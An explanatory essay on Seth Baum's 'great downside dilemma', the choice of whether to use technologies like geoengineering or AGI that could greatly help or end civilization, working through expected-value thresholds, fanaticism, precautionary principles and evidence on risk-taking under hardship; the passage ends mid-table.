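# The great downside dilemma: whether to use risky technologies in desperate circumstances

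## What is the great downside dilemma?

The great downside dilemma is the choice of whether to use a technology that would greatly improve the human condition if it works but could end civilization if it fails. The alternative, abstention, means bearing whatever hardship the technology would have relieved. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research group, named the dilemma in 2014. His main examples are stratospheric geoengineering, which would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable across most of the domains in which humans are.

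Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, begins with a game of Russian roulette. For a million dollars, the player spins the cylinder of a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger once. Baum would refuse, and he guesses that most of his readers would too. He then imagines a player who is broke, has a chronic illness they can't afford to cure, and may not have many years left anyway. This player might reasonably consider the same game, because they have less to lose and a million dollars might buy health, extra years and basic comfort.

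Baum makes two claims about this player without separating them. One is psychological, that the game "might start to look more attractive". The other is about justification, that desperate circumstances can sometimes warrant desperate risks. Either can be true without the other. Someone worn down by debt may take a gamble that is bad for them even given their debt, and someone else may be too frightened to take a gamble that is good for them.

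When a whole civilization faces the dilemma, four things matter: how it would fare without the technology, in welfare and in chances of survival; how much better it would fare if the technology works; the probability that the technology fails; and the severity of the failure. In Russian roulette, the last two are known, since the chance is one in six and the result is death. For a new technology, the probability can't be calculated so simply, and failure could mean anything from a collapse that people eventually recover from to human extinction. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Baum defines a "downside dilemma" as any decision with a promised benefit and a risk of significant harm. He calls this one great because the stakes include the seven billion people alive when he wrote and every later generation, even any that might settle other planets.

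### A choice made in calm times

This definition does not require desperate circumstances. Of Baum's two historical precedents, only the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, took place in such circumstances. American scientists carried it out during wartime, although some of them had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The other precedent dates from 1974, which Baum describes as a relatively calm and ordinary year.

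On 16 November 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message to M13, a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away. Its 1,679 binary digits, arranged in the right grid, form a crude picture that includes a human figure, the shape of DNA, the solar system and the telescope. The astronomers sent it as part of a ceremony for the telescope's refurbishment, not in response to a crisis such as war or famine. Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* calls the transmission "a bit of a throwaway stunt".

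Baum still counts the message to M13 as a great downside dilemma, because nobody knew what an answer would bring. Some people expect extraterrestrials to share scientific knowledge or even solutions to human problems, and others expect them to enslave or kill us. The case is a rather weak example of danger, because there may be nobody in M13 to receive the message, and a reply could not arrive until some 50,000 years after the ceremony. Baum assumes that the probability of catastrophe from messaging is relatively low, though he adds that this is debatable. The case is more useful for showing that hardship belongs in the baseline of the analysis. A miserable baseline can make odds acceptable that would be unacceptable from a comfortable one, but the kind of choice is the same.

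The message had critics from the start. According to Zaitsev's *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (2006), the Nobel laureate Martin Ryle, a radio astronomer, publicly proposed banning any further attempts. Emma Chapman, a radio astronomer at the University of Nottingham, says quite a few people were angry because they had not given permission (Central Florida Public Media, *What comes next?*, 2026).

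Today's opponents of messaging mostly want to listen first. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, call for a moratorium until there is an international consensus. They point out that nobody can say the risk of transmitting is zero. They also think it too early to give up on listening, since astronomers have so far searched the equivalent of 1.6 cups of water out of all the world's oceans. Zaitsev replies that if every civilization only listens, there is nothing to hear. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) reports that Doug Vakoch, who heads METI International, defends messaging as an experiment to find out whether anyone answers.

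The question is still open half a century later. In June 2026 the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) asked scientists who confirm a signal not to reply before international consultations. A footnote excludes unprompted messages, such as the Arecibo message. SETI Institute head Bill Diamond told Central Florida Public Media that such messaging is not happening now because it is so controversial.

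### Expected value

People usually compare gambles by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a raffle ticket costs $2 and gives a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $150, its expected value is $1.50, so a regular buyer loses 50 cents a ticket on average.

The value of playing Russian roulette depends heavily on what is counted. The player has a five-in-six chance of winning a million dollars, so the expected winnings are about $833,000, yet most people would still refuse to play. The calculation must also include the player's possible death. For the sick and destitute player, that loss is smaller and each dollar does more good, so the same game can have a negative value for one person and a positive value for another.

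Baum applies the method to civilization with a hypothetical case. Suppose an AGI is as likely to kill everyone as it is to double the number of people, all of them living as well as people do now. The expected number of people is then the same whether or not anyone launches it. If the odds are 51% to 49% in favour of doubling, launching gives a slightly higher expected number. Baum asks whether humanity would then want to launch, and what it should do if success multiplied the population by ten or a thousand. He leaves these questions open. By the same arithmetic, the break-even chance of killing everyone is 90% for a tenfold gain and 99.9% for a thousandfold gain. Anyone who finds those risks unacceptable has to reject either the number of people as a measure of value or the rule that expected value should decide.

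The messaging debate has a different trouble, which is that nobody knows what to put into the sum. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending a message as

$$U_M = p_d \langle M \rangle - C$$

where $p_d$ is the probability that extraterrestrials detect it, $\langle M \rangle$ is the expected value of their response, and $C$ is the cost of transmitting. The dispute is over whether $\langle M \rangle$ is positive or negative. People who assume harm conclude that humanity should send nothing until the search for signals succeeds. People who assume benefit conclude that it should start sending whatever is cost-effective. Haqq-Misra's third policy sets the term at zero, which leaves only the cost, so anyone willing to pay may transmit until somebody finds a signal.

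Haqq-Misra also offers a proof that the sign is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could work it out before contact. He imagines a machine that halts only when it reaches a verdict on messaging, and appeals to Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. The proof runs in the wrong direction, because proving a problem undecidable this way requires showing that solving it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra shows only that the messaging question can be written as a question about halting, which is also true of many easy questions. This leaves the informal point that only an actual detection would settle the matter. But calculating an expected value requires probabilities, not certainty, and Baum thinks that careful study of how an encounter might go can bring some progress.

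### Background risk and launch risk

For a technology, the background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe that continues while the technology goes unused, and the launch risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe from using it. A loose tile over a front door involves both kinds of risk. The background risk is the small chance each day that the tile falls on somebody, which continues for as long as the tile stays there. The launch risk is the one-time chance of a bad fall when someone climbs a ladder to fix it.

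Small yearly risks add up. Baum cites an analysis that put the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% per year. If those rates held steady, the chance of at least one nuclear war within a century would be between about 10% and 63%. Baum says nuclear war becomes virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years, but at the lower rate it would take thousands, since the chance after 300 years is only about 26%.

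Baum also compares the risk of launching an AGI with the risk of going without one. Suppose an AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If a successful AGI would remove all the other dangers, launching it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. The argument for launching depends on that condition. If the other dangers stayed the same after a successful launch, humanity would have to survive both the launch and those dangers, and its chance of survival would fall to 20%.

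### Whose interests count

If the people of a village cut down all of their old wood, they would have one very warm winter, but the wood would take a century to regrow. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, they should weigh the warmth against what they and their children will need later. On an impersonal view, they should also count the interests of people who might live there in a hundred years.

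The two views can disagree about whether to gamble with civilization. Baum's bet, with a 50% chance of doubling the population and a 50% chance of killing everyone, breaks even on an impersonal headcount. It is a terrible bet for the people already alive, who face a 50% chance of death and no improvement in their quality of life if they win. A different technology might cure every living person of a fatal disease at a 1% risk of extinction. The living would have good reason to accept, because most of them stand to gain decades. On an impersonal view, the 1% risk also includes the loss of every future generation, so the cure may not be worth it. The impersonal view therefore supports taking more risk in the first case and less in the second.

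Baum wants people to make these decisions with the long-term interests of civilization in mind, so he takes the impersonal view. Much of his worry about small risks of extinction depends on that view.

### Technologies without the dilemma

Many useful technologies pose no great downside dilemma because, by Baum's criterion, they do not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe above what it would otherwise be. They may still be disruptive, expensive or dangerous in ways that fall short of catastrophe.

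Baum discusses three technologies that pass this test. Sustainable design, which ranges from advanced solar technology to the bicycle, lowers the risk of environmental catastrophe, and its benefits in saved energy or better health often outweigh its cost. Nuclear fusion power would use fuels that could last for thousands to billions of years, and could run without significant radioactive waste. A fusion reactor could in principle help someone make material for nuclear weapons, but Baum notes that this risk is lower than with today's fission reactors. A technology that replaces something more dangerous can therefore pass the test without being perfectly safe. Space colonization would let humanity survive the destruction of the Earth. Baum sees relatively little risk in it but opposes investing in it for now, since refuges on Earth would give more protection for the money. A technology that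 passes the test may still not be worth funding, but people can judge it by ordinary costs and benefits.

Messaging to extraterrestrials is a borderline case. Its defenders often argue that Earth is already visible. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch, Som and colleagues, 2012) describes the argument that any watchers could detect life here from the sunlight Earth reflects, so a radio message reveals nothing new. If that is right, messaging adds no significant risk and there is no dilemma. Baum, a co-author of that paper, discloses that Lone Signal, a 2013 messaging project, paid him to contribute to a risk analysis of its transmissions. The analysis found no significant risk because the transmitter was no stronger than the radio and television signals that constantly leak from Earth. This defense is harder to make for a powerful beam, which makes Earth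 easier to detect in the direction it points, so whether messaging poses the dilemma can depend on the strength of the transmitter.

### Where the idea came from, and what Baum concluded

Baum first presented the idea on 17 March 2014, in a talk at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in Stockholm. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who announced the meeting on his blog that January, wrote that its purpose was to keep humanity from running "blindfolded at full speed into unknown and dangerous territories" (Häggström 2014). Baum wrote in his announcement on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's site that the talk drew loosely on his earlier work about geoengineering interrupted by social collapse. The abstract used geoengineering as its illustration and mentioned biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI only in passing. The full paper appeared in the journal *Physica Scripta* that December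 and discussed both geoengineering and AGI at length.

Baum gives no general answer to the dilemma. He says it depends on the details of each technology's risk and on what the human condition would otherwise be. In 2014, he thought nobody yet had a good answer for geoengineering. He allowed that a world in serious trouble might be right to take the risk of AGI, or might be right to suffer through without it.

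Baum writes that if civilization could endure the hardship but not survive the failure, abstention may be best, however painful the hardship and however unlikely the failure. Taken literally, this is much stricter than expected value, because no improvement in people's lives could outweigh any chance of collapse. It would have forbidden the 1945 test for anyone who thought that the test had any chance of igniting the atmosphere and that the world could get through the war without the bomb. The rule no longer requires abstention when abstaining is dangerous too. In Baum's example, where the gamble carries a 50% risk and abstention a 60% risk, a person who cared only about survival would take the gamble.

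## When does hardship make a gamble with civilization worth taking?

Hardship can make life worse for a civilization, and it can make the civilization less likely to survive. How much risk a hardship justifies depends on which of these it mainly does. Suppose a surgeon offers an operation that will either cure a patient or kill him. A man with a worn-out hip would be risking his life only to end his pain, since the hip won't kill him. A man with a failing heart may feel well but could die within a year without the operation, so he can weigh one risk of death against another.

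### Measuring by welfare

Suppose that a successful technology would bring about a world worth $S$, that abstaining leaves the world at its baseline $B$, and that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, so that it counts as 0. If $p$ is the chance of catastrophe, launching has an expected value of $(1-p)S$. It is better than abstaining when

$$(1-p)S > B, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{B}{S}$$

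The quantity on the right is the acceptable-risk threshold, the risk at which launching and abstaining are equally good. Let $S$ be 100. If the baseline is 60, the threshold is 40%. If a war or a run of failed harvests lowers the baseline to 20, the threshold rises to 80% even though the technology is no safer, because people now have less to lose and more to gain.

The threshold depends on how the outcomes compare with extinction, which is scored as zero. If failure would leave survivors in a state worse than extinction, with a negative value $C$, the threshold becomes $(S-B)/(S-C)$. With $C$ at −100, the 80% in the example falls to 40%. If failure means extinction but the baseline itself is below zero, the threshold rises above 100%, so even certain extinction would count as an improvement. Most people who got that result would recheck how they had scored the baseline.

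### Measuring by survival

Someone who cares only about the long-term survival of civilization would make a different comparison. Let $s_0$ be the chance that civilization survives without the technology, and $s_1$ its chance of surviving after a successful launch, over the same period. Launching improves the chance of survival when

$$(1-p)s_1 > s_0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{s_0}{s_1}$$

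If $s_0$ is 0.9 and $s_1$ is 0.99, the threshold is about 9%. The baseline welfare $B$ does not appear in this formula, so a world with a welfare of 20 and a world with a welfare of 60 have the same threshold if they are equally likely to survive.

In the miserable world, the highest acceptable launch risk is 80% judged by welfare and 9% judged by survival. Between those thresholds, launching offers short-term relief but lowers the chance of long-term survival. At a risk of 30%, for example, it raises expected welfare from 20 to 70 but cuts the chance of survival from 90% to about 69%.

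Hardship changes the survival threshold only if it changes the chance of survival, $s_0$. If the failed harvests also make a fatal war more likely, and $s_0$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the threshold rises from 9% to about 39%.

How low $s_0$ is depends mostly on man-made dangers. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, argue that natural dangers are small. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which would have been very unlikely if natural dangers had more than a 1 in 500 chance per century of wiping us out. They get a stricter limit of 1 in 5,000 from our close relative *Homo erectus*, which lasted about 1.8 million years. (They put the chance of lasting so long at those rates below 2% in both cases, though for *Homo erectus* it is 2.7%.) A long record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since a species that had died out would not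 be here to examine its record. But it is more reassuring than our short record of living with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

### Temporary and permanent hardship

Welfare and survival can go into one formula. Let $V_0$ be the value of the whole future if civilization survives without the technology, and $V_1$ its value if civilization survives with it. Launching then has the higher expected value when

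$$p < 1 - \frac{s_0V_0}{s_1V_1}$$

Suppose civilization would last another 1,000 centuries, and the hardship takes away 80% of the value of the first. $V_0$ is then 99.92% of $V_1$. With the same survival chances as before, the threshold rises only from 9.09% to 9.16%, because the other 999 centuries keep their full value.

If the hardship would last forever and take 80% of the value of every century, the threshold for acceptable risk is about 82%. A person who cares about the long term can therefore accept a large risk to escape permanent misery, even if the misery does not threaten survival. Whether a hardship justifies a gamble depends on how long it would last and whether people could wait for a safer version of the technology, which may be better than launching now or never launching.

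### Baum's two puzzles

In Baum's puzzle, an AGI will either double the population or kill everyone. If we measure value by the number of people, $S$ is twice $B$, so the threshold is 50%. A shift of one percentage point from even odds therefore determines the decision.

Baum doesn't discuss hardship in this puzzle, but it is easy to add. If people without the AGI live half as well as they would with it, success brings twice as many people, each living twice as well, so $S$ is four times $B$ and the threshold for acceptable launch risk rises to 75%. Measured by survival, however, the launch looks poor with or without hardship. Even if a successful AGI guaranteed survival forever, a 50% launch risk would be acceptable only if civilization had less than a 50% chance of surviving without it.

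His other puzzle, which sets a 50% launch risk against a 60% chance of dying out anyway, meets that condition. Since $s_0$ is 0.4, launching improves the chance of survival if $s_1$ is above 0.8. A successful AGI therefore has to cut the remaining chance of dying out from 60% to less than 20%, but it does not have to remove every other danger.

The answer also depends heavily on the 60% estimate of the danger of abstaining. If the real figure is 40%, the threshold is at most 40% and the launch is a mistake. Someone who wants to launch has a motive to exaggerate this danger, and is hard to prove wrong because nobody can count how often civilizations like ours die out. If Beckstead and Ord are right about natural risks, most of the danger would have to come from people, and people can sometimes reduce such dangers without an AGI.

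### However painful and however unlikely

Baum claims that abstention may be best no matter how painful the hardship or how unlikely the failure. This is a special case of the survival formula. If civilization is as likely to survive the hardship as it would be to survive after a successful launch, $s_0$ equals $s_1$ and the threshold is zero. Any launch risk is then too high, however severe the hardship.

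This claim holds only if the two chances are exactly equal. If a successful launch would raise the chance of survival from 99.9% to 100%, the threshold is 0.1%, and a launch risk of one in a million would be well worth taking. The claim also depends on giving no weight to relief from the hardship. Suppose civilization will certainly last $N$ centuries unless the technology destroys it, each century is worth 1, and the hardship would reduce the total value by $h$. Abstaining is then worth $N-h$ and launching is worth $(1-p)N$, so launching is better when $p$ is below $h/N$. If the hardship takes 80% of the value of one century, the highest acceptable risk is $0.8/N$, which falls as the future gets longer.

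| Future at stake | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 8% |
| 100,000 years | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 |
| 1 billion years | about 1 in 12.5 million |

Baum thinks civilization could last billions of years on Earth and longer in space, and that humans might be the only intelligent civilization in the universe. On those assumptions, the highest acceptable risk is tiny but not zero, because some risk is small enough to be worth taking as long as the future has finite value. Someone who thinks no risk is small enough must believe either that the future has infinite value or that survival takes absolute priority over welfare. Baum asks whether any risk to civilization can be small enough to justify taking it, but does not settle the question.

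### The trouble with tiny probabilities

Giving the future this much weight makes almost every decision, including whether to launch, depend on differences in the chance of extinction that are too small to measure. If a billion years are at stake, changing that chance by one in a million is worth as much as 1,000 good years, over twelve times the value of relieving the hardship in the example. A government choosing between curing a painful disease and building a railway would have to ask which was less likely, even by one in a million, to lead to extinction.

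*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse, and for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is even better. Someone who would endure any hardship to avoid any risk to an immense future is a fanatic in this sense. Fanaticism can also support taking the gamble, because a fanatic who saw a tiny chance that an AGI would save civilization might launch it even in comfortable times.

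It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. This looks like a good trade. He then offers more trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and they die that night.

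Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing such gambles has one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory favours giving up any sure benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- A timid theory sometimes favours turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

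The proof uses a series of trades like the devil's. If a theory is not timid, some larger prize always justifies a slightly lower probability of winning. Enough of these trades will bring the probability as close to zero as anyone likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure benefit at the start, which makes the theory reckless.

The same problem arises for losses. On a negatively reckless theory, many years of certain suffering are better than a chance, however small, of suffering for enough additional years. Baum's strict abstainer similarly accepts certain hardship to avoid a minute chance of losing an enormous future.

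One way to avoid recklessness is to cap how valuable the future can be. Someone who counts no more than 1,000 centuries would accept a risk of up to 0.08% in the example above, however long civilization might last. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that a cap makes the value of helping people depend on things that have nothing to do with them. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, the universe's value would already be close to the cap, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing. They also find it especially hard to believe that there is a limit on how bad things can get, since additional years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

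Another escape is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. But people can divide any outcome into many less likely ones. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each improbable enough to ignore, but it would be absurd to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties. This still gives strange results near the cut-off, where a chance of creating one life can count as better than a very slightly smaller chance of creating $10^{80}$ lives. Ignoring small risks is also dangerous if there are many of them. A thousand projects that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending civilization together have about a 1% chance of doing so.

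A person could instead accept recklessness. In its defence, Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our intuitions may be unreliable when the numbers are so large. But recklessness breaks some very plausible rules of choice. Suppose a lottery has a one-half chance of yielding 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of yielding 4, a one-eighth chance of yielding 8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, though every prize is finite. By that measure, the lottery is better than any prize it can give, so a player would trade whatever they won for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory runs into a similar problem, even if it does not use expected value. With a few weak assumptions, such a theory also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit is better than any finite benefit. Hardship would then hardly matter if both launching and abstaining had some chance of leading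 to an endless future.

These problems undermine Baum's claim about failures "however unlikely", but they weaken the case against large risks much less. A person can refuse a 10% chance of ending civilization in exchange for relief from a temporary hardship without being a fanatic. In the example, the acceptable risk was already below 0.1% with a future of only 100,000 years.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

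The thresholds are of limited use if nobody can estimate $p$. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes uncertainty, where people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, where they do not even know all the outcomes.

Maximin, a simple rule for decisions under uncertainty, means choosing the option with the best worst case. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities. If civilization can endure the hardship, the worst result of abstaining is misery and the worst result of using the technology is collapse, so anyone following maximin will abstain. They will abstain however deep the misery or large the benefits, as long as collapse is worse than the misery. They reach the same conclusion as Baum's strict abstainer without assuming anything about the size of the future.

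Maximin is too cautious to use everywhere. Suppose one option has a value of either 7 or 6, and another has a value of either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better, which means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This would be silly if the 5 had only a 1% chance of happening.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls. People must have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable possible outcomes. And the threats must be realistic. Gardiner gives the everyday example of home insurance, where homeowners pay a small premium they can afford to avoid a loss they could not bear.

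The last condition keeps people from having to guard against every disaster that someone can imagine. Jeroen Hopster, another philosopher, notes that Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". Hardship makes the condition about gains harder to meet, because a starving society cares more about getting food than a comfortable society cares about becoming richer. The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, and severe hardship may not be. Gardiner's rule therefore supports abstention most clearly when people have least need of the technology. In desperate times it may not apply at all, which leaves open whether the gamble is right.

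A rival rule, minimax regret, does take hardship into account. Regret is the difference between what people got and the best they could have got. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose again that success is worth 100 and catastrophe 0. With a baseline of 60, a failed launch brings a regret of 60, and abstaining from a technology that would have worked brings a regret of 40, so the rule favours abstention. With a baseline of 20, the regrets are 20 and 80, so it favours launching.

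Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret to maximin because it gives some weight to missed benefits. Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case, which only maximin does. Another objection is that, in the launch example, minimax regret switches its recommendation when the baseline is half as good as success, as expected value would if the chance of catastrophe were 50%. Following it therefore amounts to assuming a 50% risk, and not knowing a technology's risk is a poor reason to assume that.

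### The precautionary principle

Governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger version from the 1998 Wingspread Conference calls for precautionary measures even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity.

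The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to launch a risky technology. But most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs and do not want to forbid every activity that might increase the chance of catastrophe. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) gives the example of AI research, which most people who know about its catastrophic risks still support for benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnoses. He argues that precaution is difficult to combine with trade-offs like these.

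One way to combine them is to overlook small increases in catastrophic risk but forbid large ones, whatever the benefits. Suppose a government overlooks any increase of less than one percentage point. It approves ten projects in turn, each of which brings great benefits and adds half a point of risk. Each time, it prefers the world with the new project to the world without it. But the ten together add five points, so it should also prefer the world with none of them to the world with all ten, which makes its preferences circular. Stefánsson proves that this problem arises even if the government has no exact probabilities and can only judge which catastrophes are more likely than others.

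The government could instead set a limit on the total risk and ignore anything below it. This avoids the circularity, but the government may then find each pesticide acceptable on its own but the whole set unacceptable, even if the pesticides do not interact. To apply the limit properly, it would have to consider every pesticide anyone might ever propose at once, which is impossible.

Stefánsson admits that defenders of precaution may be able to accept this second result, and it does seem less damaging than going round in a circle. There is nothing irrational about a family budget that covers any one of ten holidays but not all ten. But somebody has to keep track of the total, because separate limits for each technology would not protect civilization from the sum of the risks.

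His proofs do not apply to complete ignorance, where people cannot even say which of two disasters is more likely, though he thinks we are almost never that ignorant. They also have no force against someone who rejects all trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary benefits, but that person is again the abstainer who would endure anything to avoid any risk. Some defenders say that such proofs miss the cases precaution is meant for, in which people know very little or cannot compare the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* answers them by extending an earlier proof by Martin Peterson to both kinds of case.

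Precaution might still make sense as a habit of mind even if no exact rule for it works. *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation together fit our intuitions better than his single principle does. This account may describe careful people well, but it does not tell them whether to use a risky technology.

### When both options may be catastrophic

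Precaution is most useful when one of the options is safe. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that once a technology like geoengineering exists, "even a decision to do nothing is still a decision". If doing nothing might also end civilization, there is no safe option.

In Baum's puzzle with the 50% and 60% risks, the worst case is extinction whether or not anyone launches the AGI, so maximin ranks the two options equally. A precautionary principle that forbids serious threats to humanity would forbid both launching and abstaining. The Wingspread version seems to break the tie by putting the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity, but this works only if letting humanity die out does not count as an activity. *Geoengineering and the Precautionary Principle* (2010) similarly concludes that most versions of the principle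 offer limited guidance, compared with other ethical principles, in what it calls self-defeating scenarios.

The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, denies that precaution is paralysing. Critics say a truly cautious person would never cross the road. Read replies that staying at home forever is not cautious either, because a lack of exercise is dangerous too, and that people should ask what is safest on balance. He also holds that it is "just not okay to gamble with some kinds of harms", and that not knowing how bad a harm could be makes preventing it more urgent.

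This works well for Read's own example, greenhouse gas emissions, where he sees a relatively small benefit on one side and an open-ended danger on the other. It does not work when the danger is open-ended on both sides, because deciding what is safest on balance then requires judging which catastrophe is more likely or worse. Read thinks people can answer such questions mostly through experience and ethical judgment instead of calculation, but they still have to weigh one danger against the other.

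The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Maxipok amounts to the survival formula, except that permanent misery can count as a failure to survive. In Baum's second puzzle, it favours launching if a successful AGI would remove the other dangers.

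Maxipok gives no weight to temporary suffering except to break ties, so it can require people to endure a terrible century for a slightly better chance of surviving into the next. Applying it also requires estimating probabilities, though not necessarily exactly. Stefánsson describes a planner who thinks that solar geoengineering would make a warming catastrophe less likely but might cause some unforeseen disaster. The planner cannot quantify either effect but may still have good reason to think that the reduction in one risk outweighs the increase in the other.

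## Do people and governments take bigger risks in hard times?

Baum guesses that a sick and destitute player would find Russian roulette more attractive than a comfortable player would. Psychologists, economists and biologists have tested similar guesses, mostly using small sums of money for people and seeds for birds. Hardship seems to make some people gamble more, but it makes a larger number more cautious. Governments may behave differently, because a leader who decides to gamble may bear only a small part of the loss.

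### Gambling to avoid a loss

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. They argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they already have, rather than by how rich it would leave them.

In one problem, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of people took the certain money. When the choice was between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% chose the gamble, although they would lose 200 more on average. Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal the reflection effect. They explained it by saying that each further pound matters less than the one before, for losses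 as well as gains. Losing 4,000 does not feel a third worse than losing 3,000, so a one-in-five chance of losing nothing seems worth the extra risk.

Kahneman and Tversky's participants were students and university staff, and no more than 141 of them answered any one problem. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. The results matched the originals for 94% of the problems, though most of the effects were smaller. Five of the six effects they tested appeared consistently in every country, but the reflection effect appeared in 73% of their tests across problems and countries.

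*Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a replication of several other well-known problems, reports that 84% of people avoided the gamble when the choice was about gains, compared with 56% when it was about losses. Facing a loss therefore raised the share of gamblers from 16% to 44%, but most people still preferred the certain loss.

The pattern also reverses when the probabilities are tiny. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between losing 5 pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, but 83% chose to lose the 5 pounds, much as people pay for insurance. Someone who behaves as prospect theory describes might therefore gamble on a technology with an 80% chance of failure, yet put up with some hardship to avoid one with a 0.1% chance.

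Hardship is different from loss. A family that has been poor for generations may not see its poverty as a loss, while a banker whose bonus has just halved may feel the loss keenly. If prospect theory is right, people should gamble most after their circumstances suddenly worsen, when they still compare their lives with how they used to be. Ruggeri and colleagues asked their participants about income, debts and financial strain, and none of these consistently predicted their choices.

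### The desperation threshold

A different line of research began when the biologist Thomas Caraco and his colleagues let hungry yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, choose between two feeders. One always gave four seeds, and the other gave one or seven with equal probability, also averaging four. The birds preferred the steady feeder at 19°C but the variable one at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm.

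Suppose a junco has time for one more feeder visit before dark. If it needs three seeds to last the night, it will survive by choosing the steady feeder but has a 50% chance of dying if it chooses the variable one. If it needs five, it will die unless it chooses the variable feeder, which gives it an even chance of surviving. According to what biologists call the energy budget rule, animals should avoid risk when they are getting enough food and seek it when they are not.

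Other animals have fit the rule less closely. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided the riskier feeding spots when food was quick to reach. When food took longer to reach, they no longer avoided the riskier spots, but they did not prefer them either. The paper calls the evidence for the rule mixed. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a later revision of the rule by Lim and colleagues, who argue that an animal with an extremely low or high energy budget should be indifferent to risk.

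De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, apply the same reasoning to people. They assume that everyone has a desperation threshold, a level of resources below which a person can't meet their basic needs. Falling below it is very bad, but once someone is well below it, falling a little further makes less difference. They write the value of having resources $x$, measured from the threshold, as

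$$U(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} + \frac{x}{50}\,\mathbf{1}_{x>0}$$

The first term rises steeply around zero and flattens out on both sides. The second applies only above the threshold, where each extra unit of resources adds the same small benefit. Suppose three people can each take the same fair bet, winning or losing 2 units on a coin toss.

| Resources now | Value of refusing | Average value of betting |
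|---|---|---|
| 20 above the threshold | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 above the threshold | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 2 below the threshold | 0.12 | 0.26 |

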